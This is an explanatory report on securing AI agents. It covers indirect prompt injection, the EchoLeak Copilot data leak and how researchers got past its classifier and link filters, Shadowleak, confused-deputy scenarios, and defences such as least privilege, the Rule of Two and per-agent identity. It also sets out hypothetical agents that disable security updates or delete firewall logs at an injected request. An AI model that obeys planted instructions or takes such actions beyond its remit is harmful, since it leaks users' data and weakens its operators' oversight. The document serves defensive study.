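# AI agents as an attack surface: the expertise and monitoring that deployments require of security teams

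## What an AI agent is and what a security team does

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The chatbots that became common in 2023 mostly took a question and returned text, and a person decided what to do with it. An agent given the same question can search a mailbox or query a database, read the results, and decide what to do next. Businesses began to deploy agents in large numbers from late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a standard way for its models to call outside functions. They now use agents mainly to write software and answer customers, and increasingly for other office work.

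To be useful, an agent usually needs access to things that an organisation protects, such as customer records, source code or the ability to change a live system. It also tends to read material that outsiders wrote. The security team has to judge whether that combination is acceptable in a given case and notice when it goes wrong.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a mailbox or delete a file on its own. Ordinary software around it, often called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output, and holds the passwords and keys those actions need.

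In the standing instructions, the operator tells the model what the job is and what it must not do. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or running code. Each comes with a short description that the model reads to choose between them. Memory holds the conversation and the results so far, and in many products it also holds notes that carry over from one agent session to the next. An agent session is one continuous run, from the request to the last action.

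The planning loop turns these parts into an agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of published research on attacking agents, divides the loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute it, and update the state. The harness repeats these steps until the agent has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. Some agents have a separate planner that first splits the goal into smaller tasks, and some start other agents to handle parts of the work.

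### One request, followed through

In a hypothetical example, an online kitchen appliance shop uses an agent to handle support tickets. The agent has tools to read email in the support mailbox, query the customer database and open web pages. It cannot send email, so it leaves a draft in the ticket for staff to check and send. A customer writes to ask why a kettle ordered nine days ago has not arrived.

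1. The new email triggers an agent session. The harness gives the model its instructions (answer questions about orders, promise no refunds, leave a draft), the descriptions of the three tools and the number of the ticket.
2. The model writes a short structured request to fetch the message. The harness checks that the request has the right form, logs in to the mailbox with its own credentials, and adds the customer's message to the text in front of the model.
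3. The message contains no order number, so the model asks for a database search on the sender's address. Back come the order, the dispatch date and a link to the courier's tracking page. So do the customer's home address, phone number and four years of purchases, because whoever built the tool made it return the whole record.
4. The model asks for the tracking page. The parcel is at a depot, where the courier is waiting for a flat number.
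5. The model now has its answer and calls no more tools. It writes a draft asking the customer for the flat number. The harness saves the draft, stores a one-line note in memory in case the customer writes again, and ends the session.

No developer wrote that sequence in advance. The model chose it based on the ticket, and a different ticket would have produced a different sequence, so a reviewer can learn only part of what the agent will do by reading its code. The model worked from a single stretch of text that combined words from the shop, the customer and the courier, and models cannot reliably distinguish the parts they should obey from the parts they should treat only as information. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agent used its own logins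 throughout, so the database recorded a query by the support agent and would have done so regardless of whose words had led to it.

The shop would probably connect the three tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Without a standard, developers have to write separate code to connect each combination of agent and system. With MCP, whoever runs a system such as the customer database also runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. When the agent connects, the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The harness gives the model this list. If the model picks a tool, the harness sends the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. The server may run on the shop's own machines or belong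 to another company. The protocol sets the format of the messages, but it cannot guarantee that a tool's description is accurate or that the server does only what is described.

### Attack surface and least privilege

An attack surface is all the points at which someone could influence a system or take something from it. For the support-ticket agent, this includes the support address, since anyone can write to it. It also includes every web page the agent might open, the agent's memory, the MCP servers and the people who maintain them, and the keys in the harness. The customer database is included because it is worth stealing and because customers write some of the text in it, such as their names and delivery notes. The web tool can carry information out of the shop as well as into it, because fetching a page sends a request to whoever runs that page.

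Dehghantanha draws two boundaries in such a system. Outside content is treated as hostile when it enters the model's context. The model itself is treated as an "untrusted code generator", whose output the harness must validate before anything runs. The second boundary is less obvious, but it is needed because even a model the shop bought from a reputable company may follow instructions in hostile text it has read, and the request alone doesn't show whether that text prompted it.

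Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The agent in the kettle example needed one customer's current order and one courier's website. A strict design would give it a read-only database account that returns only the order status of the person who wrote in. It would also restrict the web tool to the couriers the shop uses and make the credentials expire when the session ends. These restrictions limit what anyone gains by putting misleading text in front of the model, although they don't make it harder to put the text there. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement. The drawback is that the agent will fail on some legitimate tickets, which is one reason developers tend to grant more access than they should.

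### What a security team does

The work described here may occupy dozens of people in separate departments at a large company, or a single administrator and an outside contractor at a small one. The functions are much the same in both cases, and all of them existed before AI agents.

The team keeps an inventory of which systems exist, who owns each one, and what each can reach. An entry for the support-ticket agent would list its model, tools and accounts, and the manager responsible for it. The team cannot assess or monitor a system it doesn't know about. Agents make the inventory harder to keep complete because an employee can often start one without asking anyone.

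Before deployment, the team does threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could attack it. Dehghantanha offers a starting list of five adversaries for agents, and each has a counterpart at the shop. An outsider with no special access can write to the support address. Someone who controls content the agent reads might own a web page it opens. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component such as an MCP server, and an insider can edit the agent's instructions. The fifth is a legitimate outside service that an attacker has taken over, which could be the courier's site.

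Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. The testers try to achieve what a real attacker would want, and report how they did it so that the owners can fix the weakness. They look for faults in code and configuration, as they would in conventional software, but for an agent they must also test how the model responds to text written to mislead it. A single attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, is weak evidence because the same input can produce different behaviour on different runs.

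Once a system is live, the security operations centre monitors it. Its analysts, who often work in shifts around the clock, receive alerts, decide which ones are real and pass the serious ones on. Two kinds of software supply most of what they see. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on laptops and servers, where it records which programs start, which files they touch and what they connect to. It flags suspicious patterns and can cut a machine off from the network. Central log analysis collects records from many systems so that rules can link events that look harmless on their own, such as a password reset followed by a large download from a new location. Both depend on someone having defined what suspicious activity looks like. But an AI support agent may query the customer database four hundred times a day as part of its normal work, and a query that serves an attacker may look just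 like the others.

Incident response begins when an alert turns out to be real. The responders contain the damage, find out what happened, remove the cause and restore normal service. Security teams are well practiced in the first steps for a stolen laptop, but for an agent, someone has to know how to stop the session, which credentials to revoke, and whether the agent's memory contains something that would cause the incident again later.

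### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, is non-binding guidance that gives the common position of six government cyber agencies from five countries on these issues. The Australian centre wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May 2026. The agencies address government, critical infrastructure and industry, and mark each set of recommendations as mainly for developers, vendors or operators of agents.

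The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. The document's example is a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made at set-up, for instance a system that checks an agent's permissions once when it starts and never again.
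- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways their developers did not foresee. An agent with the goal of keeping a server running might switch off security updates, because updates mean restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one agent's error can become the next agent's input.
- Accountability risks concern the difficulty of establishing afterwards why something happened, when several agents each made part of a decision and the logs are long, repetitive and scattered.

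The categories overlap. For example, the agencies list under behaviour a scenario in which an agent that installs software patches also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider added that request to a routine one. The agent can do this because it has write access to the whole file system and obeys a user outside the privileged IT group, so the problem is at least as much one of privilege. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the document gives no figures on how often any of them occurs. It is better read as a checklist of risks to consider than as evidence of what is going wrong in practice.

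Much of the advice would be familiar to any security team: keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with what is running, building threat models from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, red-teaming before and after deployment, rehearsing incident response, and monitoring continuously. The agencies want organisations to do this within their existing cyber security frameworks and advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline.

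The agencies' most restrictive recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They add that simpler automation, or dropping a low-value process, may carry less risk than an agent. This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The opening lines describe agents already at work in critical infrastructure and defence, and many of the recommendations, such as human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, would matter little to an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies tell operators to grade an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". On a plain reading, the support-ticket agent's work is sensitive because it handles home addresses and phone numbers,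 yet answering customers is one of the most common uses of agents in business.

### How widely organisations run agents

In 2025, agent deployment was still in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The best recent figures from a source that does not sell security products come from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents, or taking them past the pilot stage, in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The functions respondents named most often were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Accounts in IT and software engineering commonly have broad access to a company's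 systems.

These figures are employees' reports about their employers, not a count of firms. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by the investor Benaich (2026). It asked about agents only if respondents' organisations already used AI regularly, according to a footnote in the full survey report, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Nearly nine in ten respondents were in that group, so the restriction inflates the figures only slightly.

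Growth looks much faster in usage data. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who are not software developers. Each week, more than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once. This is OpenAI's research on its own product, and they found that adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it.

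Official figures are lower. In June 2026 about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology and 18% used large language models, according to the ONS, Britain's national statistics office. The agents discussed here run on language models, so the share of those businesses knowingly using them is presumably below 18%. However, 55% of employees told the ONS that they use AI for work or education. The 35% and 55% figures measure slightly different things, but the ONS suggests that some of the gap comes from staff who take up AI tools on their own. Larger businesses were also much more likely than smaller ones to say they were unsure how extensively they used AI.

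## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection against the shop's support-ticket agent by planting text that the agent will later read. The attacker doesn't need to log in to the agent or change its settings. The planted text might be in an email, a web page, a calendar entry or a customer's delivery note. The agent's user may never see it, because software can extract text that doesn't appear when a file is displayed or printed.

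*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which Howard gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. A test of two assistants on one quiz cannot show how often this happens, but it is still instructive because the hidden text looked like part of the task rather than an attack.

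People often confuse indirect prompt injection with direct prompt injection and jailbreaking. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, as when a visitor to a public chatbot tries to override the operator's rules. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, and the person typing usually wants the output. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. The user asks for something ordinary, and the agent uses that user's access on behalf of a stranger. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who think the term means jailbreaking dismiss the problem as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

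Ordinary phishing has to trick a person into clicking a link or giving up a password, but an email containing a prompt injection only has to mislead the model that processes it, and the employee who received it may never open it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and any AI assistant that processes the message. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and the attempts they found may not have succeeded, but attempts are no longer confined to research.

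### Why the flaw may never be fully fixed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies behind the guidance on agents, published an argument in December 2025 that this weakness may be permanent. Its technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, was writing a blog post for security professionals, so the piece carries less weight than formal guidance. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack that gave it its name. The argument runs as follows:

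1. A database treats commands and data differently. A command is something the database engine carries out, while a customer's name is something it stores or looks up. SQL injection becomes possible when a developer pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, so that the engine mistakes part of the text for a command.
2. Because the engine can tell the two apart, developers can make it do so. In a parameterised query, the developer fixes the command first and passes the visitor's text separately. The engine will not run that text, whatever it contains.
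3. A language model makes no such distinction. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one.
4. Developers therefore have no boundary to enforce. They can encourage a model to treat some text as data, but this only lays a distinction over a technology that does not have one.
5. There may never be an equivalent of the parameterised query. Organisations should assume that some injections will succeed, and limit the damage those can do.

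David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always induce to misuse its authority. If an agent can call tools, an attacker could, in the worst case, do as much harm as if they had direct access to those tools. An organisation that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its safeguards may have to do the job without a language model.

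In the post, David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and their owners had done little about the problem. Safer defaults made the attack rare, but only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave if companies build language models into most of their applications before they consider prompt injection.

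The first three steps are hard to dispute for current models. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) likewise describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all language models. The fifth step follows less securely from the fourth. A system with no built-in boundary might still learn to respect one almost every time, much as a sensible employee can read a fraudulent letter without obeying it. On this point, David C mostly writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly fix the flaw, but in one place states flatly that the risk can't be mitigated.

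The practical advice doesn't depend on settling that question. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes approach until something works, can easily send a thousand differently worded emails. A model that resists 99% of them still fails ten times, whereas a parameterised query keeps blocking SQL injection however many times the attacker tries.

### What the defences can and cannot guarantee

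Developers can train a model to rank instructions by where they come from, so that the operator's rules outweigh anything written in a web page. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out. The ranking is also hard to apply because much of an office agent's job is to act on requests in the material it reads. A customer's email asking to change a delivery address, for example, is an instruction in untrusted text that the shop wants the agent to handle. The model has to judge whether the sender is entitled to make the request, and often can't tell from the wording of the email.

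Marking takes fewer resources. The harness labels outside text before the model reads it, for instance by putting tags around it. Microsoft found that marking can make injection harder, according to David C. The harness can guarantee that the label is accurate because it can track where it fetched each piece of text, but the model may not act on the label.

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that scans incoming text for injected instructions and blocks what it recognises. Filters stop crude and familiar attacks. David C advises particular caution about blocking known phrases, because attacks can be reworded endlessly. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that would count as failure in web security. A strict filter will also block some ordinary business email, which is full of instructions.

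David C puts most weight on designs in which conventional software limits what the system can do, and cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on the subject. In such a design, one model sees only the trusted request and writes the plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return pieces of information that the harness inserts into the plan. At the shop, the plan might be to find the order, check the tracking and draft a reply. A customer's email could supply the order number but not add a step.

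This guarantees which actions the agent will take, however cleverly someone words the email. But the email could still change the content of those actions, for example by supplying another customer's order number or distorting what the reply says. The design also works poorly for tickets where the next step depends on what the customer wrote, and those tickets are often why the shop wanted an agent instead of a simple script.

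Model developers don't promise that their models will resist hidden instructions by themselves. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, describes a coding agent that finds text in a code repository telling it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The guide calls instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own. It relies on repository rules that block the change, and on permissions that let the agent propose code but not put it into production. OpenAI accepts that the agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, as long as the harm stops there.

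### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of indirect injection in a widely used business product involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells AI security products, found that they could make Copilot leak company data by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft disclosed it on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

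Before answering an employee's question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history for relevant material, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the full report by the researchers who found the flaw. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email them, so a stranger's message could appear in the search results alongside internal documents.

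Anything in the model's context at that moment could be sent outside the company. According to Aim Security's question-and-answer page *EchoLeak*, that included the conversation so far, any documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could open only files that the employee had the right to see, so one email would have exposed far more from a finance director's account than from a trainee's.

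The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. In Ravia's account, the email took effect when the employee asked Copilot something and the search returned the message, not while Copilot was reading mail in the background, as press reports described. The model then followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive data into a reference to outside content in its answer. To display the answer, the employee's software automatically tried to fetch that content, and the request carried the data to the attacker. The answer gave no sign that an outsider had influenced it.

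The people who found the flaw got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier should have caught the injected instructions, a second filter should have removed outside links from the answer, and a browser policy should have stopped the page from loading content from unapproved sites. Ravia is fairly sympathetic about the classifier's failure, because the email's text could pass for instructions to its human recipient, which makes it inherently hard to detect, and because developers have few good examples of real injections to train a classifier on.

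Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, says that the company has fully mitigated the problem and that customers don't need to do anything, but it doesn't say what changed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, says that Microsoft began to strip certain links and images from incoming outside content and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. It also notes that the restriction makes Copilot less useful, because Copilot may ignore relevant information. Neither change would give the model a boundary between instructions and data.

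The fix took about five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very slow. Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them. Customers could probably have done little in the meantime, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. According to Aim's question-and-answer page, however, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Both statements could be true if Microsoft added that setting with the fix.

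No customer is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft told Goldman this, and its advisory lists the flaw as not exploited. Three days after the disclosure, CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). These statements probably all rest largely on Microsoft's own checks, since Microsoft ran the service and was best placed to search for signs of an attack across all its customers.

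Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond Copilot into other systems, and the database's analysts judged that it did not. Either view is reasonable when an assistant leaks files its user was allowed to read.

Aim describes EchoLeak as the first prompt injection attack for stealing data from a major product that did not depend on any specific user action. This is more convincing than Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a live product. Researchers had already demonstrated similar leaks, and no criminal is known to have used this one. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

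Similar flaws have appeared since. In an attack called Shadowleak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a Gmail account, send private mail to an outside address. The attack worked every time in their repeated tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer's endpoint monitoring might have recorded nothing. In 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another data leak in Copilot. It required the victim to click a link, so it falls between phishing and injection, but The Next Web placed it in the same class as EchoLeak. Researchers found SearchLeak within about a year of Microsoft closing an earlier route for data to leave Copilot.

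### Limiting what an agent can combine

To steal data, EchoLeak needed a way for an outsider to put text in front of the model, access to private data, and a route for the data to leave. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users never to allow all three in one agent. The advice is attractive because it works even if nobody detects an attack. Willison directs it especially at people who connect tools from different suppliers through MCP, because a vendor can secure its own product but can't control what a customer connects to it. A single tool can also supply all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

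Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers in October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or the developer must add another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, as well as sending data out.

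Willison still found the rule too permissive, because Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* that this pair can do harm even with no private data to steal. For example, an agent that runs the shop's public social media account could post an attacker's message under the shop's name. Meta accepted the point and changed the label. In its guidance, Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that even a compliant design can fail if users approve warnings without reading them.

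The support-ticket agent breaks both rules. It reads strangers' emails and can see customer records. The shop stopped it from sending email, but it still has the third property because data can also leave through the web tool.

The shop can't give up untrusted input. Meta suggests that a personal email agent could read only messages from trusted senders such as close friends, but a support desk has to read mail from strangers.

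Without access to private data, the agent could explain the returns policy but couldn't look up an order. A narrower restriction would keep it more useful. David C cites a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. The database tool would then return only the sender's own orders, and the mailbox tool only the sender's own messages. The software behind the tools would have to enforce this, because a misled model might request any record. An attacker who wrote in would learn only about their own orders. The agent would fail on tickets from people who write from a second address or ask about a present that someone else bought. Sender addresses are also easy to forge, so the shop would need a better way to verify who wrote.

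The shop could also block the ways data could leave. If it removed the web tool, the agent could still see that the kettle had left the warehouse, but an employee would have to find out that the courier was waiting for a flat number. Alternatively, the harness could open only the tracking link stored in the order record, a limit similar to one Meta proposes for a hypothetical travel assistant. The model would then never choose an address, but the agent could no longer open a customer's link to a photo of a damaged kettle. The shop would also have to stop its ticketing screen from automatically loading outside images in drafts, because data would have escaped through that kind of loading in EchoLeak.

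With both restrictions in place, the agent could answer the kettle ticket, but staff would still need to read each draft before sending it, because a hostile email could lead the model to promise a refund that isn't owed. OpenAI discusses a very similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and cautions against relying too heavily on this final review. Rejecting a bad draft stops that message, but the agent has already read the records, and the data may have left by another route.

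## The permissions and identities agents act under

A hostile email can lead a shop's support agent to request any record in the customer database. Whether the request succeeds depends on the account the agent uses and on what the database checks. Identity and access management is the field of security that covers who may do what in a system and the records of who did it. The field is decades older than AI agents, and many of the mistakes organisations make with agents' access are ones they made earlier with ordinary software.

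### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the system's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user could not have changed directly.

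In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) attributes the fault to a program that conflates its authority to act with the choice of what to act on. The compiler used its own permission on a target someone else had chosen. Agents do this constantly, because the records they look up are usually mentioned in text they have read.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent:

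1. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. It reviews these permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so inherits the agent's privileges.
4. Using carefully crafted requests, the attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.
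5. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

The fourth step fits the definition well, since the attacker had no right to approve payments and the agent did. The third is less clear, because if the tool held a copy of the agent's credentials, the attacker could have used them directly, without a confused deputy.

The difference affects the remedy. An organisation can make a stolen credential useless by cancelling it or letting it expire. In a true confused-deputy attack, the credential never leaves the agent, so a short lifetime does little. The payment system would have to check whom the agent was acting for and refuse the request if that person could not have approved the payment. Limiting the agent's access helps in both cases, and it would probably have helped most here, because an agent that corresponds with suppliers and prepares approvals doesn't need permission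 to release money.

Every log entry in the scenario could be accurate, because the agent did approve the payments. But the entries don't record where the request came from, so an investigator cannot tell these payments from the hundreds the agent approved properly.

### Whose account the agent uses

An agent can use an employee's account, an account shared with other programs, or its own. The choice determines how much an attacker gains from a stolen credential and how much the organisation can prove afterwards about what happened.

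| Account | What a stolen credential gives away | What the log can prove |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's | Whatever that employee can reach through it | The account acted, but perhaps not whether the person or the agent was using it |
| A shared service account | The combined access of all the programs that use it | One of those programs acted, but not which one or for whom |
| The agent's own | What that agent can reach | Which agent acted and, if the system records it, for whom |

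Employees often choose the first arrangement because it is easy to give an agent their password or run it on a laptop where it has the same access they do. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular person did something and cannot credibly deny it. Banks and hospitals depend on non-repudiation. An employee whose agent moved money could truthfully say they never approved it, and the log could not show whether they had.

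One advantage of using the employee's permissions is that a junior employee can't use the agent to reach files that only a director may open. This doesn't protect against an outsider whose text the agent reads, as EchoLeak showed.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team on a tight deadline that connects a purchasing agent through an existing service account with broad procurement permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find contracts awarded without competition and supplier bank details changed during a data "fix", which the finance system approved automatically. The example involves no attacker. The investigators have chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened on its own. A team might hesitate to shut off the account if other programs still used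 it, because they would stop too.

Most specialists favour the third arrangement. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. *Securing AI Agents* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's summary of comments filed with NIST, lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among the supporters of unique credentials and narrow permissions. Some of these organisations sell identity products, but the advice matches what security teams already do for human users. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes that each agent's identity be short-lived as well as unique.

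A separate identity is not enough, because the procurement agent acted under a trusted identity and its logs were still misleading. A more useful log entry would name the agent and the person it was working for, and link to the message or ticket that started the task.

### When systems check permissions, and how long access lasts

Another of the six agencies' scenarios resembles the kettle shop example. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component and, because the agent still relies on permission decisions the system stored earlier, can reach account-management functions that should require a new check each time. The agent isn't isolated from the other agents, so the attacker then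 moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

A check at start-up determines whether the agent may use the customer database at all. If software outside the model checks every action, it can also determine whether the agent may read a particular order for a particular ticket at that moment. The result can change during the session, for instance when staff close the ticket or when the agent requests a second customer's address.

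The checks can be fast. In Tallam's reference implementation, each decision took less than ten microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action. That figure covers only the core of the policy engine, and Tallam did not test the full design on live agents. Writing rules precise enough to be useful is likely to be a larger burden than running the checks.

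Many existing authorisation systems decide each request without reference to earlier ones, so they can also miss the dangerous combinations that Willison describes. Tallam proposes keeping a record of the session and blocking an agent that has read confidential material from sending anything outside until the session ends. This would enforce something like Meta's Rule of Two while the agent runs, so the shop would not have to remove a tool from every session in advance.

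How long a credential lasts also affects how much a thief can do with it. Many agents use an API key, a secret string that a program presents to use a service, or a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. According to NIST, people often leave these unprotected in configuration files and logs. A stolen key that never expires is just as useful to a thief a year later, while a token that lasts fifteen minutes and gives access to one customer's order is much less useful.

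Systems can also bind a token to a separate secret key, which the program must prove it has whenever it presents the token. A token copied from a log is then useless without the key. NIST cites a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession that works this way. Binding offers little protection if an attacker has taken over the machine that stores both the token and the key, because the attacker can then use them as the agent would or request new tokens.

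Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. Some systems, though, accept a token by checking its digital signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. This is another reason to keep token lifetimes short. Several organisations that wrote to NIST asked for revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute, since an agent can do a lot of damage while an administrator looks for the right account.

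### Agents that act for other agents

Delegation makes authorisation harder. Suppose an employee at the shop asks a planning agent to sort out a late delivery, and the planning agent starts a second agent to check the tracking. The second agent then sends a request to the order database. Tallam argues that existing authorisation systems typically check only the most recent caller, and so lose the information needed to judge whether the whole chain of delegation justifies the request.

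Tallam's remedy is to make authority shrink at each step, an idea from older research on access control. The permissions that count are those that every member of the chain holds and that have not expired. In set notation, where *P* is what each one may do in this task:

*P*(effective) = *P*(employee) ∩ *P*(planning agent) ∩ *P*(tracking agent)

If the employee may read orders, change addresses and issue refunds, the planning agent may read orders and issue refunds, and the tracking agent may only read orders, then the chain as a whole may only read orders. An attacker who takes over the tracking agent can't issue a refund, however persuasive the attack. Tallam also binds the permissions cryptographically to the chain, to stop an agent from claiming a chain with broader permissions.

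This limits what the tracking agent can do itself, but the tracking agent can still pass a misleading answer back to the planning agent, which can issue refunds. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) mentions a disclosure by the security research group Unit 42 in which a subordinate agent slipped a stock trade into a routine response. Reducing authority down the chain would not have been enough if the agent above had the right to trade. David C takes from Willison and Bista the principle that a model handling someone's text should have only that person's privileges. This would help if it also covered text from other agents, because the planning agent would lose its power to issue refunds while it worked on the tracking agent's answer. The planning agent would also become slower and more awkward to use, since another component would have to decide when to restore that power.

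### NIST's work on agent identity

In an August post, NIST argues that organisations can fix much of this with existing standards. One is OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. Another, SPIFFE, gives running software an identity that other systems can verify. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity. NIST had announced the post as a guide to the principles a durable design needs, so it is advisory and not a technical standard that products can be tested against.

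Delegation is the main thing agents add to ordinary access management. An employee's job changes slowly, so the IT department can assign permissions to match. An agent may exist for two minutes, act for one person and then another, and start further agents that nobody planned for. Some of the newer specifications NIST points to address this directly. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for permission for a particular transaction instead of a whole category. Transaction Tokens would carry the original request's context along the chain of delegation, to help ensure that authority narrows at each step. NIST says existing standards still need to evolve for agents, and the organisations that sent it comments similarly regard its main digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation.

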